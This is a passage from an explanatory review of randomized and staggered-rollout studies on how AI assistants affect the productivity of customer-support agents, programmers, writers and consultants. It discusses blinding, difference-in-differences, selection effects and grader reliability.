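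Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of a deep-learning computer-aided detection system on adenoma detection during colonoscopy*, randomly assigned 1,010 patients to a real detection system or a sham one. Alarms appeared on a second monitor that only an observer could see, and the observer reported them, so neither the doctor nor the patient knew which system was running. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 34% of patients with the real system and 28% with the sham, a relative increase of 23%. The margin of error was wide, and its lower end was close to no effect.

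There is no sign that doctors' knowledge of when they were using the software greatly inflated the results of later trials. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* pools 48 trials, with 38,986 patients, that compared such software with ordinary colonoscopy. The three products with the best-supported results raised the detection rate by 15% to 26%. The blinded trial's 23% falls within that range, although the hospitals and products differed.

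Some trials found no clear gain. In *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting*, a trial at seven hospitals in Europe and Canada, doctors found adenomas in 38.4% of patients with the software and 37.7% without it. In a trial of 1,373 patients described in *Late-breaking trials in IBD*, the figures were 54.7% and 53.9%. Both control groups had much higher detection rates than the 28% in the Chinese trial, so there may have been fewer missed adenomas for the software to find. For this tool, the control group's detection rate may matter more than whether the doctors are blinded.

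### Why a chat assistant is harder to fake

Wang and colleagues could blind the doctors because the software helped by giving brief alerts, which someone else could pass on. Real detectors also raise false alarms, so a doctor who checked an alert and found nothing could not conclude that the system was a sham.

A support agent who asks a chat assistant for a draft reply will read it and soon know whether it is useful. A sham assistant would therefore have to write plausible but unhelpful replies, which would waste the agent's time or lead her into mistakes. The control group would then do worse than it would with no assistant, and the trial would overstate the real one's value.

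Researchers who test large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, have had trouble with blinding. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a trial with beginners in biology, the researchers wrote that they could not blind participants because no placebo for an LLM exists. They warned that expectations might have biased their results. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a laboratory trial, participants knew whether they had access to a chatbot, but the researchers blinded almost everyone else. Participants used nicknames such as "Wise Wolf", and only two coordinators knew which group each was in.

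*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends two partial measures. Researchers can give the control group the same screen with the AI features switched off, so that they don't mistake the effect of a better layout for an effect of the AI. They can also log when people work, pause and revise, to check whether one group is trying harder. Neither measure hides from workers whether they have the AI, though a company comparing two real assistants could hide which one each worker has.

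Employers need to know how an AI tool affects workers who know they have it, but a fully blinded trial has no data on such workers. *Causal Effects in Blinded Trials* (2026) gives medical researchers a way to estimate this kind of effect from blinded data. The method produces a range of possible values that depends on what researchers assume about how people would react.

### When managers can see who uses the AI

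Workers' belief in AI can inflate the gain a trial measures, but being watched while they use it can reduce that gain. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace for remote work, to sort 50 blurred images into categories such as cat, clock and truck. Workers first gave their own answer for each image, and if the AI disagreed, they could keep it or switch to the AI's. They knew that the AI was right 85% of the time.

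A personnel specialist would then score the workers, and the best had a higher chance of being invited back at double the pay. Almog told a third of the workers that the specialist would see only how many answers they got right, and told the rest that the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew that the specialist's job was to predict accuracy on the same task with the same AI, so they had no good reason to avoid its advice.

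| | AI use hidden from the specialist | AI use visible to the specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Answers switched to the AI's | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Final accuracy | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Accuracy gained from the AI | 23.8 points | 20.3 points |

Workers whose AI use was visible spent about two seconds longer on each first answer, but those answers were no more accurate, and the workers did not become better at spotting the AI's mistakes. They rejected more of its advice, good and bad, and their gain from the AI was 15% smaller.

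Almog also asked the workers which quality they wanted their public feedback to mention. When the feedback would not cover AI use, 12% chose confidence in their own judgment, compared with 26% of workers who had been told it would show whether they used AI more than average. Their fear of looking bad had some basis, because when Almog paid returning workers to rate each other's results, they penalised three extra uses of the AI's advice slightly more than one wrong answer. Almog also assured the specialist that all the workers had good track records, and told the workers so, but this made no difference.

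This effect does not cancel out between groups, as the effect of ordinary observation might, because only the group with the tool has AI use to hide. Researchers often log who uses a tool to estimate the effect of use, and workers may assume that their manager reads the logs. At a company where managers praise heavy users, staff might instead accept bad advice to look enthusiastic, which would also lower their accuracy.

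### How much to subtract

The sham experiments do not justify taking a fixed percentage off every open trial's result. In five of the six comparisons in the first table, belief improved measured performance by about 1% or less, and in the other it came with a drop of about 4%. But the uncertainty range in the second word-puzzle experiment extends to about 10%. Belief could account for all of a 2% or 3% gain in an open trial, but it is unlikely to account for most of a 25% gain on a similar task. The 3% that enthusiasm added in the invented support team is larger than any gain in these experiments, but well within their uncertainty.

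Belief in the AI may matter more in a real job than in these experiments. The two word-puzzle experiments took about 15 and 40 minutes and the letter task about 17, and participants could do little except concentrate. Workers on the job can also change which tasks they take on, much as the Tanzanian farmers planted the labelled modern seed on better land. A trial of sham AI alone cannot measure gains that need both a working tool and a user who trusts it. The two-by-two design tries to measure those gains.

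Claims based on workers' own impressions deserve more skepticism. People in the second word-puzzle experiment expected a 16% gain from a system that did nothing, and after 40 puzzles they still thought it had helped. Workers surveyed about time saved could therefore report a gain where none exists.

Correcting for visible AI use would instead raise the estimated gain. If visibility shrank the support team's gain by the same proportion as in Almog's experiment, a true 10% gain would appear as about 8.5%. This is only a rough guide, because the proportion comes from a single half-hour job. Employers can reduce this error by keeping individual usage logs away from managers and telling staff that they have done so.

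## Customer support: a staggered rollout, from 2020

The sham experiments were too short to show whether an assistant still helps after months of ordinary work. Some of the first evidence on that came from a company that gave an AI assistant to its customer-support agents in 2020 and 2021. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond analysed the company's records in *Generative AI at Work* (2023), which the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published in 2025.

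The company sells business software to small firms in the United States. Its agents, most of them in the Philippines, answer technical questions in chats that typically last about 40 minutes. The assistant ran on GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. The assistant's supplier had trained the model further on past support chats, giving extra weight to those handled by the best agents. The assistant suggested replies, which agents could use, edit or ignore, and linked to technical documents.

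In the main rollout, office managers scheduled agents for training without random assignment. Agents got the assistant after a three-hour online session. Two trainers with other full-time duties ran all the sessions, and the contract capped the number of users, so some agents started months before others and many never started. Managers tried to avoid disrupting service by sending members of the same team to different sessions. On average, 5% of a team's active agents had the tool in October 2020 and 70% in January 2021. The data cover 3 million chats and 5,172 agents, of whom 1,636 got the tool during the study and 3,517 never did.

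### Four averages

Economists call this a *staggered rollout*, and they can use people still waiting for a tool as the control group for those who already have it. The usual method is *difference-in-differences*, which needs only four averages. The averages below are invented.

| Issues resolved per hour | September | November | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents who got the tool in October | 2.0 | 2.5 | +0.5 |
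| Agents who got the tool in January | 1.7 | 1.9 | +0.2 |

Comparing the groups in November gives a gap of 0.6, but the early group was already ahead by 0.3 in September. Comparing the early group with its own past gives 0.5, but the late group also improved, perhaps because November's questions were easier. Subtracting one change from the other removes both problems:

(2.5 − 2.0) − (1.9 − 1.7) = 0.3

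The tool therefore added 0.3 resolved issues per hour, or 15% of the early group's starting level.

This works only if the early group would also have improved by 0.2 without the tool, an assumption known as *parallel trends*. If the managers had sent their fastest learners to the first sessions, and these agents would have improved by 0.35 anyway, the tool's real effect would be 0.15, half the calculated effect. Researchers can't test the assumption directly, so they check whether the two groups followed similar trends before October. The estimate also depends on whether the groups would have grown by the same amount or the same percentage. With the same percentage, the early group would have reached 2.24 without the tool, and the effect would be only 0.26.

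### From 24% to 15%

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used a regression to do the same calculation for all agents and months at once. When they compared agents in the same location and month, the tool added 0.47 resolved issues per hour, or 24%. When they also compared agents with their own earlier performance, the gain fell to 0.37. New agents improve quickly even without the tool, so a third regression also accounted for how many months each agent had been in the job. This left a gain of 0.30, or 15% of the 1.97 issues per hour that agents resolved before they got the tool.

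The falling estimates show why the managers' choices matter. Agents who later got the tool were already resolving 2.0 issues an hour, compared with 1.7 for those who never got it. In a simple comparison, part of that difference would have looked like an effect of the tool.

Most of the gain came from speed. Chats became 3.7 minutes shorter, and agents handled about 15% more per hour, partly by running several at once. The share of problems resolved rose by 1.3 percentage points, which could be chance, and customer satisfaction did not change.

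Beginners gained the most. Agents in their first month resolved 0.7 more issues an hour, while those with more than a year's experience hardly changed. Agents with two months' experience and the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no tool. The most skilled fifth worked no faster overall, and their resolution rates and satisfaction scores fell slightly. The assistant was trained on the work of the company's best agents, so its suggestions offered them little that was new, and some may have accepted a suggestion when their own answer would have been better.

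The 15% estimate is less certain than its small margin of error suggests. In a staggered rollout, the standard regression also compares agents who get the tool later with agents who already have it. If the tool is still improving the earlier group's performance, the regression subtracts that improvement from the later group's gain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried four estimators that avoid this problem and got gains of 0.22 to 0.58 issues per hour, or roughly 11% to 29%. They describe these results as similar. All four show that the tool helped, but the largest is more than twice the smallest.

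### The pilot

In August 2020, before the rollout, the company ran a small randomized trial in which it gave the assistant to roughly half of about 50 chosen agents. The researchers had no record of who was in the control group, so they compared the 22 agents who got the tool with all the agents who didn't have it. This weakens what should have been the study's cleanest evidence, because the 50 agents may not have been typical, and the comparison brings back the selection effect that randomization had removed.

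The 22 agents resolved 0.20 more issues an hour, a gain of about 10%, with a margin of error from 2% to 19%. This is consistent with the main result, but also with a much smaller one.

### Novelty or learning

The gain in agents' speed appeared in the first month, grew slightly in the second and stayed level until the data ended, five months after an agent started using the tool. Agents also followed more of its suggestions over time, especially those who had ignored most of them at first. Short-lived enthusiasm for a new tool cannot explain this, because the gain should then have faded, as the gains from classroom computers did in longer studies. A lasting belief in the tool or pressure from managers still could, since every agent knew who had it.

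The assistant sometimes broke down for a few minutes to a few hours. In September 2020, for example, a software engineer crashed it while testing how much traffic it could handle. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used these outages to see how agents performed without its suggestions. Agents who had used the tool for a few months still finished chats 15% to 25% faster than before they had it, while those who had used it for only a month were not much faster. The improvement was concentrated among agents who had followed its advice most closely. They seem to have learned better ways to diagnose a problem or calm a customer and kept using them.

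The evidence from outages is weak. Outages were rare, and the estimates for different periods after adoption range from almost nine minutes faster to nearly a minute slower. In this comparison, chats were also getting shorter before the agents received the tool, by about two minutes overall and by up to four among the agents who later followed its advice most. This makes the parallel-trends assumption doubtful here, and some of what looks like learning from the AI may be improvement that was already under way.

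### Strengths and weaknesses of the rollout study

The company's software recorded how long each chat took and how many chats each agent handled, so the study did not have to rely on agents' own estimates of the time they saved. This matters because people in the sham experiments believed in gains that did not exist. Some subcontractors did not consistently record whether problems were resolved, so the headline result covers only about 56% of the monthly records.

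Only the agents could see the suggestions, so customers had no obvious way to know that an AI was involved. Their satisfaction scores were therefore close to blind ratings. Customers also wrote more politely to agents who had the tool, and asked to speak to a manager about a quarter less often. The agents knew whether they had the tool, so their side of the study has the usual problems of an open trial.

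Difference-in-differences removes a fixed gap between strong and weak agents, but it can't remove the bias that arises if managers gave the tool first to agents they expected to improve. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore used the date on which anyone in an agent's team first got the tool, instead of the agent's own date. The estimated gain rose to 0.55 issues per hour, which suggests that managers' choice of agents did not inflate the main result. But managers may also have chosen which teams went first. Later experiments avoided the problem by giving out licences by lottery.

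The company's system sent each new chat to an available agent, which could distort the comparison. For example, two agents might share four chats an hour and handle two each. If one gets the assistant, she finishes sooner and is free more often, so the system might send her 2.2 chats an hour and her colleague 1.8. The measured gap is then 22%, although the company still handles four chats an hour. This doesn't happen if customers are always waiting, because the slower agent never runs out of work. The 8.5% fall in chat length depends less on how the system assigns chats, so it is a useful check on the larger gain in chats handled per hour.

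Spillover may also have shrunk the measured gain, because agents with and without the tool belonged to the same teams, and managers coached everyone once a week. Some evidence suggests this effect was small, since the wording of strong and weak agents grew more alike among those with the tool but stayed about as different among those without it.

### The same test with a lottery

The 15% was measured with a tool built on GPT-3, which is many generations out of date, and no company would buy that tool today. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of a newer assistant, which the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba built on its own Qwen models. In early 2024 Alibaba tested it on agents who dealt with refunds, returns and deliveries for its shopping site Taobao. All had been in the job for less than a year. A lottery based on their identification numbers gave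 the assistant to 2,895 agents for four weeks, while a control group of 3,045 worked without it. The control group kept the usual tools, including a searchable library of stock replies.

Agents with access sent or edited a suggestion in about 29% of their chats on an average day, and 18% of them never did. Ni and colleagues therefore report both the effect of assignment and the effect of use. They calculated the second by, in effect, dividing the first by the amount of use that access produced.

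| | Effect of assignment | Effect of use |
|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the customer's issue | −7.9% | −27.6% |
| Length of chat | −1.1% | −4.1% |
| Customer rating, from 1 to 5 | +0.04 | +0.18 |
| Customers who came back with the same issue within three days | no clear change | no clear change |

The division assumes that the tool does nothing for an agent who doesn't send its suggestions. An agent who reads the AI's diagnosis and then types her own reply counts as not having used it, even if it helped her. Ni and colleagues found no clear effect among agents who never used a suggestion, which gives the assumption some support, but agents who sometimes read a suggestion without sending it could still bias the result.

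Whichever column is used, chat times fell by much less than the 8.5% in the 2020 study. The newer model did not produce a bigger gain, probably because the work was different. Taobao chats last under eight minutes, compared with 40 in the 2020 study, and a chatbot handles the simple cases before they reach an agent. Agents also spend some of the chat time contacting sellers or getting solutions approved, which the assistant could not speed up.

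In both studies the best agents did slightly worse with the tool. At Alibaba the top fifth got lower ratings, and more of their customers came back with the same problem. When these agents used the assistant, they spent longer in their other chats, so each customer waited longer. The trial lasted only four weeks, so it can't show whether they would have adapted.

Ni and colleagues also cite a field study by Zhang and Narayandas, in which AI suggestions made agents respond faster and improved customers' mood. By then, some companies had moved from suggesting replies to letting AI answer customers by itself. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes another randomized trial, which Alibaba ran in August 2024 with 647 workers and 680,676 chats. The AI resolved some standard requests alone, and workers stepped in when it got stuck while continuing to handle the other chats.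 Their help maintained the quality of service when the AI could not solve the problem, but was less effective when the customer was already angry. Chats per agent is no longer a good measure in such a trial, because the AI does some of the work and leaves the harder part to people.

### Randomizing the customers

Researchers can also randomize customers instead of workers. A customer who doesn't get the AI usually doesn't know that others do, so she has no reason to compete with them or feel discouraged.

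Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, report seven experiments that a large cross-border online retailer ran in 2023 and 2024. Six of them randomized customers and one randomized products. In the first, 44,614 shoppers with a question before buying got either an AI chatbot or an automatic message that no customer service was available. Sales were 16.3% higher with the chatbot, the largest sales effect in the study. Because the baseline was no service, the result is weak evidence of how the chatbot compares with a human agent. AI that refined search queries or wrote product descriptions raised sales by about 2% to 3% over the retailer's existing methods, and AI-written advertising had no detectable effect on sales.

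One of the seven was a test of AI as an aid to support agents. About 200,000 customers who didn't speak English reached agents in the Philippines, who worked in English. For some customers, AI translated both sides of the conversation in real time, and they reported 5.2% higher satisfaction. The company's analysts produced this figure, and the researchers did not have the underlying data.

When customers are randomized but the same agent serves both groups, she may learn from the AI in one chat and use what she learned in the next, with a control customer. If the outage results from 2020 do reflect learning, this carryover would shrink the measured gain. Customers can also affect one another, for example when extra demand from one group changes which products appear in the other group's search results. Fang and colleagues think this effect was minor, because they estimate that customers who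 had the AI and bought something made up less than 3% of the retailer's active shoppers.

Random assignment can fail to keep groups comparable if the AI then selects which customers reach the workers. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) describes a telemarketing trial in which a call centre randomly assigned 3,144 customers to 40 sales agents who worked with or without an AI chatbot. The chatbot handled the first, scripted part of the call and passed on the customers who seemed interested. Temple University's summary of the trial, *When and How Artificial Intelligence Augments Employee Creativity* (2025), reports that agents with the chatbot answered 2.33 times as many questions that their script did not cover and sold almost twice as many credit cards.

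The chatbot had changed which customers the agents spoke to. Suppose that 1,000 customers in each group would produce 30 sales with or without the AI, and that the AI screens out 700 who would never buy. Agents with the AI then sell to 30 of 300 people, or 10%, while the others sell to 30 of 1,000, or 3%. Sales per conversation more than triple, but total sales are the same. To avoid this selection effect, researchers must count every customer originally assigned to each group, including those who never reached a human. The count of unscripted questions is especially hard to interpret, because interested customers probably ask more of them.

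Screening out the uninterested customers also left weaker agents with the difficult conversations. They took longer over them and reported more stress, while the best agents enjoyed the work more. In the 2020 support study, by contrast, beginners gained most. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suggest that AI working alongside people helps novices, while AI that takes over the routine first step helps experts. That is plausible, but two companies are not much evidence for a general rule.

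A trial at a large technology firm randomized customers together with employees. Bloom and Moore (2026) describe the design in a public registry entry, *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning*, but have not yet posted results. Over several quarters in 2024 and 2025, the firm gave some of its sales and support staff a set of AI tools, including an assistant that listens to calls and suggests what to say. Each business customer dealt only with staff who had the tools or only with staff who didn't. Otherwise, a customer who got a poor answer from someone in the control group could have called back and had an agent with AI fix the problem, blurring the comparison. The design also lets researchers see whether the tools made customers more satisfied, led them to buy more or helped their businesses do better.

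Bloom and Moore also plan to separate two explanations for any gain: workers may learn from the tools, or the less productive ones may quit and leave a stronger group behind. The registry entry dates from May 2026, after the main trial, and two of its outcomes repeat an analysis that the firm had already done. It is therefore weaker evidence than usual that the researchers chose their outcomes before seeing the data. The firm's team runs the researchers' code and gives them only aggregate results.

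## Professionals given set tasks, from 2022

In the telemarketing trial, the AI changed which customers the agents spoke to, which changed the work the researchers were comparing. Giving everyone the same assignment avoids this. Researchers recruit professionals, randomly choose who may use the AI, and score the results with an automatic test or with graders who don't know who had help. These trials also take hours rather than the months a rollout takes. Two early ones produced some of the most quoted figures on AI at work.

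### A web server and some press releases

Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, hired 95 freelance programmers on Upwork in May and June 2022 to write a small web server in JavaScript. They randomly assigned 45 of them to use GitHub Copilot. The other 50 could still search the web and consult programming forums. The researchers timed each programmer from opening the project until the code passed twelve automatic tests. Thirty-five people in each group finished, in an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 without, a reduction of 55.8% (confidence interval 21% to 89%).

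People usually quote the result as "55.8% faster", which understates it, because taking 55.8% less time means doing about 2.3 times as much work per hour.

Several features of the trial made a large gain likely. The server was a simple program that read one piece of text and returned another without using a network, and programmers have published many similar exercises. Pay fell from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than 150 minutes, after which programmers had no financial reason to hurry. The job advert named Copilot and said that recruits would work "with or without the AI help", so the control group knew that others had the tool. The four slowest finishers, who each took more than five hours, were all in the control group, although the result held without them. The tests checked only whether the code worked, not whether it was well written. Three of the four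 researchers worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft.

Afterwards, Peng and colleagues asked the Copilot users how much time it had saved them. They also showed the control group a one-minute video advertising Copilot and asked how much time it would have saved them. Both groups' answers averaged 35%, even though one had used Copilot for an hour and the other had only watched the video. This is another reason to distrust surveys of time saved.

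*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming by instructing an AI in plain language, calls the 55% figure the most repeated productivity number in the literature it covers, and reports that every later extension to a broader population produced a lower figure. In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), engineers at Google were about 21% faster with AI on a more realistic set task. *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025) cites a six-week experiment at ANZ Bank in which the Copilot group finished tasks 42% faster.

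Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 453 marketers, managers, grant writers and other professionals online for a trial of writing. Each did two assignments of 20 to 30 minutes, such as a press release or a delicate email. Everyone did the first one unaided. Half then signed up for ChatGPT, which was two months old, while the control group signed up for an irrelevant text editor so that both groups made the same effort of signing up. On the second assignment, the control group took 27 minutes on average and the ChatGPT group 17. Graders scored the ChatGPT group's work at 4.5 out of 7 and the control group's at 3.8. Noy and Zhang summarize this as 40% less time and 18% higher quality.

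Between 10% and 20% of the control group used ChatGPT anyway, and 20% of the treated group didn't use it, so access raised use by only 60 to 70 percentage points. Dividing the 11 minutes saved by that share gives a saving of about 16 to 18 minutes from using ChatGPT.

Noy and Zhang say their gains may exceed those in real jobs because the assignments needed clear, generic prose and no knowledge of a particular company, and nobody checked the facts. A third of the treated group submitted ChatGPT's first answer unedited, and most of the others changed very little. The group's work scored no higher than raw ChatGPT answers, which the researchers also had graded, so AI alone would have been a tougher baseline than people working unaided.

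### Consultants on two kinds of task

Peng and colleagues and Noy and Zhang each tested one kind of task, and both kinds suited the AI. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), deliberately included a task that did not. They ran the experiment in 2023 with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, about 7% of the firm's consultants below management level. At the time, according to Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute (2026), there was almost no rigorous field evidence on AI and professional performance. *Organization Science* published the paper in March 2026, when GPT-4, the model they tested, was already several generations old.

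Each consultant first did a task without AI. The researchers then drew lots for three arms:

- no AI
- GPT-4
- GPT-4 plus a short introduction to writing prompts

The third arm matters to employers, who have to decide whether to pay for training as well as for the tool.

Adjusting for the score on the first task makes the comparison more precise, because researchers can compare consultants who started at a similar level. If the first score has a correlation of r with the second, the adjustment removes a share r² of the variation between people in the second score. In Noy and Zhang's control group the correlation was 0.41, so adjusting would remove about 17% of the variation and improve precision as much as recruiting a fifth more participants.

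About half the consultants worked on a new product for an imaginary footwear company. They had 18 small assignments, such as proposing ten shoes for a neglected market, dividing customers into segments and drafting a press release. Dell'Acqua and colleagues had picked work that GPT-4 could do well. Compared with the control group, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more assignments and worked 25.1% faster, and graders scored their answers more than 40% higher.

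Consultants who had scored below average on the first task improved by 43% over their own earlier score, and those above average improved by 17%. The difference probably overstates how much more the weaker consultants gained from AI, because some people score badly through bad luck and would do better the next time anyway, while some high scorers would do worse. Noy and Zhang dealt with this by checking how well early scores predicted later ones in the groups with and without ChatGPT. The correlation was 0.41 without ChatGPT and 0.14 with it, so the gap between weaker and stronger participants did narrow. This was largely because most people submitted what ChatGPT wrote, so graders were mostly scoring ChatGPT's writing.

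The other half of the consultants had to advise the chief executive of a clothing company on which of its three brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company staff. Only one answer was correct. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed the conclusion.

| | Consultants who chose the right brand |
|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% |
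| GPT-4 | 70% |
| GPT-4 and an introduction to prompting | 60% |

Overall, the consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to be right than those without it. Those who had the introduction to prompting did worst, perhaps because it encouraged them to rely on the model. The AI users also finished sooner, and graders rated their advice as better argued even when it was wrong.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the boundary between these two kinds of task a "jagged frontier", because tasks that look equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it. The choice of task therefore determines whether a trial finds a gain or a loss. If, hypothetically, AI raised the share of acceptable work by 20 points on assignments like the shoe project and lowered it by 19 points on cases like the clothing company's, a trial's overall result would depend heavily on the mix of the two.

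| Share of work like the shoe project | Calculation | Overall effect |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 19 | +12.2 points |
| 49% | 0.49 × 20 − 0.51 × 19 | about zero |
| 20% | 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 19 | −11.2 points |

All three firms use the same model and have equally able staff. The experiment did not sample the firm's real projects, so researchers could not tell how often each kind of task comes up, which they needed to know to estimate GPT-4's effect on the average consultant. The experiment is good evidence that AI can make skilled people worse at part of their job, but no evidence of how large that part is, because the researchers designed the brand case so that the model would get it wrong.

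The loss might also be smaller in ordinary work. A consultant who uses an assistant every week can learn where it fails, and a senior colleague would normally question a recommendation before it reached a client. Newer models have also changed which tasks AI handles well, so the brand case is a poor guide to where it fails today. The problem of choosing tasks remains, and it is worst when the company that sells the AI also writes the assignment.

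### Alone or in pairs, with or without AI

In 2024, several of the same researchers ran a larger experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026) analysed results from 791 staff who each spent a day developing a product idea for a real problem in their own business unit. Some worked alone and others in pairs of one researcher and one commercial specialist. Half of the individuals and half of the pairs had an assistant built on GPT-4. Evaluators who didn't know the conditions scored the proposals from 1 to 10.

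The table gives average quality in standard deviations, compared with people who worked alone without AI:

| | No AI | AI | Gain from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 0 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Pair | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| Gain from a partner | 0.24 | 0.02 | |

The gain of 0.37 equals a score about 9.6% higher. From the top row alone, the company would have learned that AI improves proposals, but from the middle row alone it would have found a gain less than half as large, which could easily be chance. The four cells together also show the gain from having a partner (0.24) and that one person with AI did about as well as two people without it, a comparison that no two-group trial of AI can make.

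The design also shows whether the effects of AI and a partner add together. If they did, a pair with AI would score 0.24 + 0.37 = 0.61, but the actual score was 0.39. This suggests that AI and a partner partly do the same job, for instance by supplying knowledge that one person lacks. Without AI, researchers proposed more technical ideas and commercial staff more market-oriented ones, and with AI this difference disappeared.

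However, the published standard errors imply a margin of error of about ±0.32 on the shortfall, so AI may help pairs as much as it helps individuals. In a four-cell trial, detecting an interaction between two treatments takes about four times as many participants as detecting a main effect of the same size.

The researchers took unusual care over how people would react to their assignment. They told participants that each would get a personalized version of the workshop, but not that other versions existed. They also judged prizes within each condition, so nobody without AI competed against someone with it. This should have limited rivalry and discouragement. But people had enrolled through a company programme to learn about generative AI, and those who spent the day without it may have been disappointed. The AI groups also had an hour of training that the others did not.

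Self-assessments can be wrong in either direction. The AI users scored higher than the control group but were 9 percentage points less likely to expect a place in the top tenth. In the sham experiments, people credited an imaginary AI with gains that never happened.

Every participant also had to write exactly five initial ideas and choose one to develop. This rule removed one of AI's advantages, the ability to produce many more ideas. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, and people with AI about 37% of the time. But the AI users' ideas were better on average, so the ones they chose were still better. A trial that let everyone write as many ideas as they liked might have found a larger gain or more trouble choosing.

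### Whether blind graders are really blind

Removing names and shuffling the texts hides who wrote them but leaves many clues about who used AI. At Procter & Gamble, proposals by people working alone averaged about 380 words without AI and almost 890 with it. Many AI users kept more than three quarters of the assistant's sentences, and the AI-assisted proposals resembled one another more closely than the unassisted ones did. Typing mistakes are also a clue, since chatbots rarely make them. In Noy and Zhang's trial, each grader read up to 14 texts in a session, enough to notice a shared style.

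*The Cybernetic Teammate* contains some checks on this. Among people without AI, longer proposals did not score higher, and adjusting for typing errors barely changed the results. The initial ideas were also better with AI, so the gain did not come only from polishing the final text. Even so, a grader who likes fluent prose will favor AI-assisted texts without knowing that AI was used. The researchers also scored the texts with an AI, but this is a weaker check because a model may give higher scores to writing like its own. A more direct test is to ask the graders afterwards which texts they think involved AI, much as the researchers in Tanzania asked farmers to guess which seed they had received.

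Researchers also measure how far graders agree. Three people graded each text in Noy and Zhang's trial, and the correlation between any two of them averaged 0.44, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Averaging several graders cancels some of their individual quirks. A standard formula gives the reliability of the average of k graders whose scores correlate at r:

reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

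With three graders and r = 0.44, the reliability of their average score is 1.32 / 1.88, or about 0.70. Reaching 0.90 would take about twelve graders. This disagreement between graders does not favour either group, but it widens the margin of error. It also makes a gain look smaller in standard deviations, because it adds to the spread of the scores. Gains of 0.45 in one trial and 0.37 in another may therefore differ only because one set of graders was more consistent.

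For yes-or-no judgments, researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two graders would reach by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two graders each pass half the answers at random, they will agree 50% of the time. Observed agreement of 98% then gives a chance-corrected score of (0.98 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.96. If both pass 90% of the answers, chance agreement rises to 82%, and the same 98% gives a score of only 0.89.

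High agreement among graders does not prove that their grades are right, because graders can share a bias. Noy and Zhang paid theirs a bonus for matching other graders' scores, which encourages careful reading but also rewards guessing what most people will like. In the brand case at Boston Consulting Group, graders were impressed by wrong advice, and the researchers could tell it was wrong only because the case had a correct answer, which a press release does not have.

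### Set tasks in 2026

Noy and Zhang found that AI narrows the gap between stronger and weaker writers, but their participants had degrees. Trials inside firms also reveal little about wider differences in education, because firms hire people with similar education for similar jobs. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?*, went outside firms and gave 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 one business problem, with or without an AI assistant. Better-educated participants outscored the others by 0.548 standard deviations without AI and by 0.139 with it, so the AI closed three quarters of the gap. An education gap remained in a later exercise without AI, so the AI had improved the work without making the workers' skills equal. A trial that ended with the first task would have missed this.

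Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, also studied more than the finished product. They asked 54 computer science students to build a variant of noughts and crosses as a web page within 50 minutes. Half used an agent, an AI that edits the code directly. The other half used a chatbot that supplied only short, generic snippets, so they had to write the program themselves. Both tools used the same model. The researchers chose the chatbot as the baseline partly because people told to work without AI often use AI anyway.

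The students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements. They then answered questions about their own code, such as what a given function did, and scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower than the chatbot group. Nobody had warned them of the test, so they had no special reason to study the agent's code, though the same is true of many programmers at work.

Everyone then had to add features using only the limited chatbot. The agent group did slightly better, apparently because they started from better code. When Balepur and colleagues compared students whose first versions were equally good, the chatbot group did better. That second comparison is weaker evidence because the AI had affected the quality of the first versions. A student who did well with the chatbot is probably a stronger programmer than one who did equally well with the agent, so matching them undoes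 some of the balance that random assignment created.

The grading was the most consistent of any of these trials. Two of the researchers checked 20 students' programs against 15 rules and agreed on 98% of the judgments. An AI model graded all the programs, and its agreement with one of the two researchers had a kappa of 0.96. Rules such as "the page is centered" require little subjective judgment, but they also measure little beyond whether the program follows the instructions.

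### Where the fixed task falls short

A set task avoids several problems that affected the customer-support studies. Participants can't pass hard cases to colleagues, and managers don't decide who starts first. Researchers can define the outcome before anyone begins. Spillover is rare because participants work apart and finish within hours. Contamination is also easier to limit than in a study lasting months, although some people in Noy and Zhang's control group, working from home, still used a chatbot.

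Set tasks leave out most of what surrounds a task at work. Two weeks after the writing trial, people who were using ChatGPT in their own jobs rated its usefulness at 3.7 out of 5, compared with 4.4 during the experiment. About a third of those not using it said it was no help in their job, mostly because it lacked information about their customers or products. The Procter & Gamble experiment was more realistic because staff worked on their own unit's problems, but most partners barely knew each other and the work stopped after a day. Evaluators judged the proposals before anyone knew which would become products that sell.

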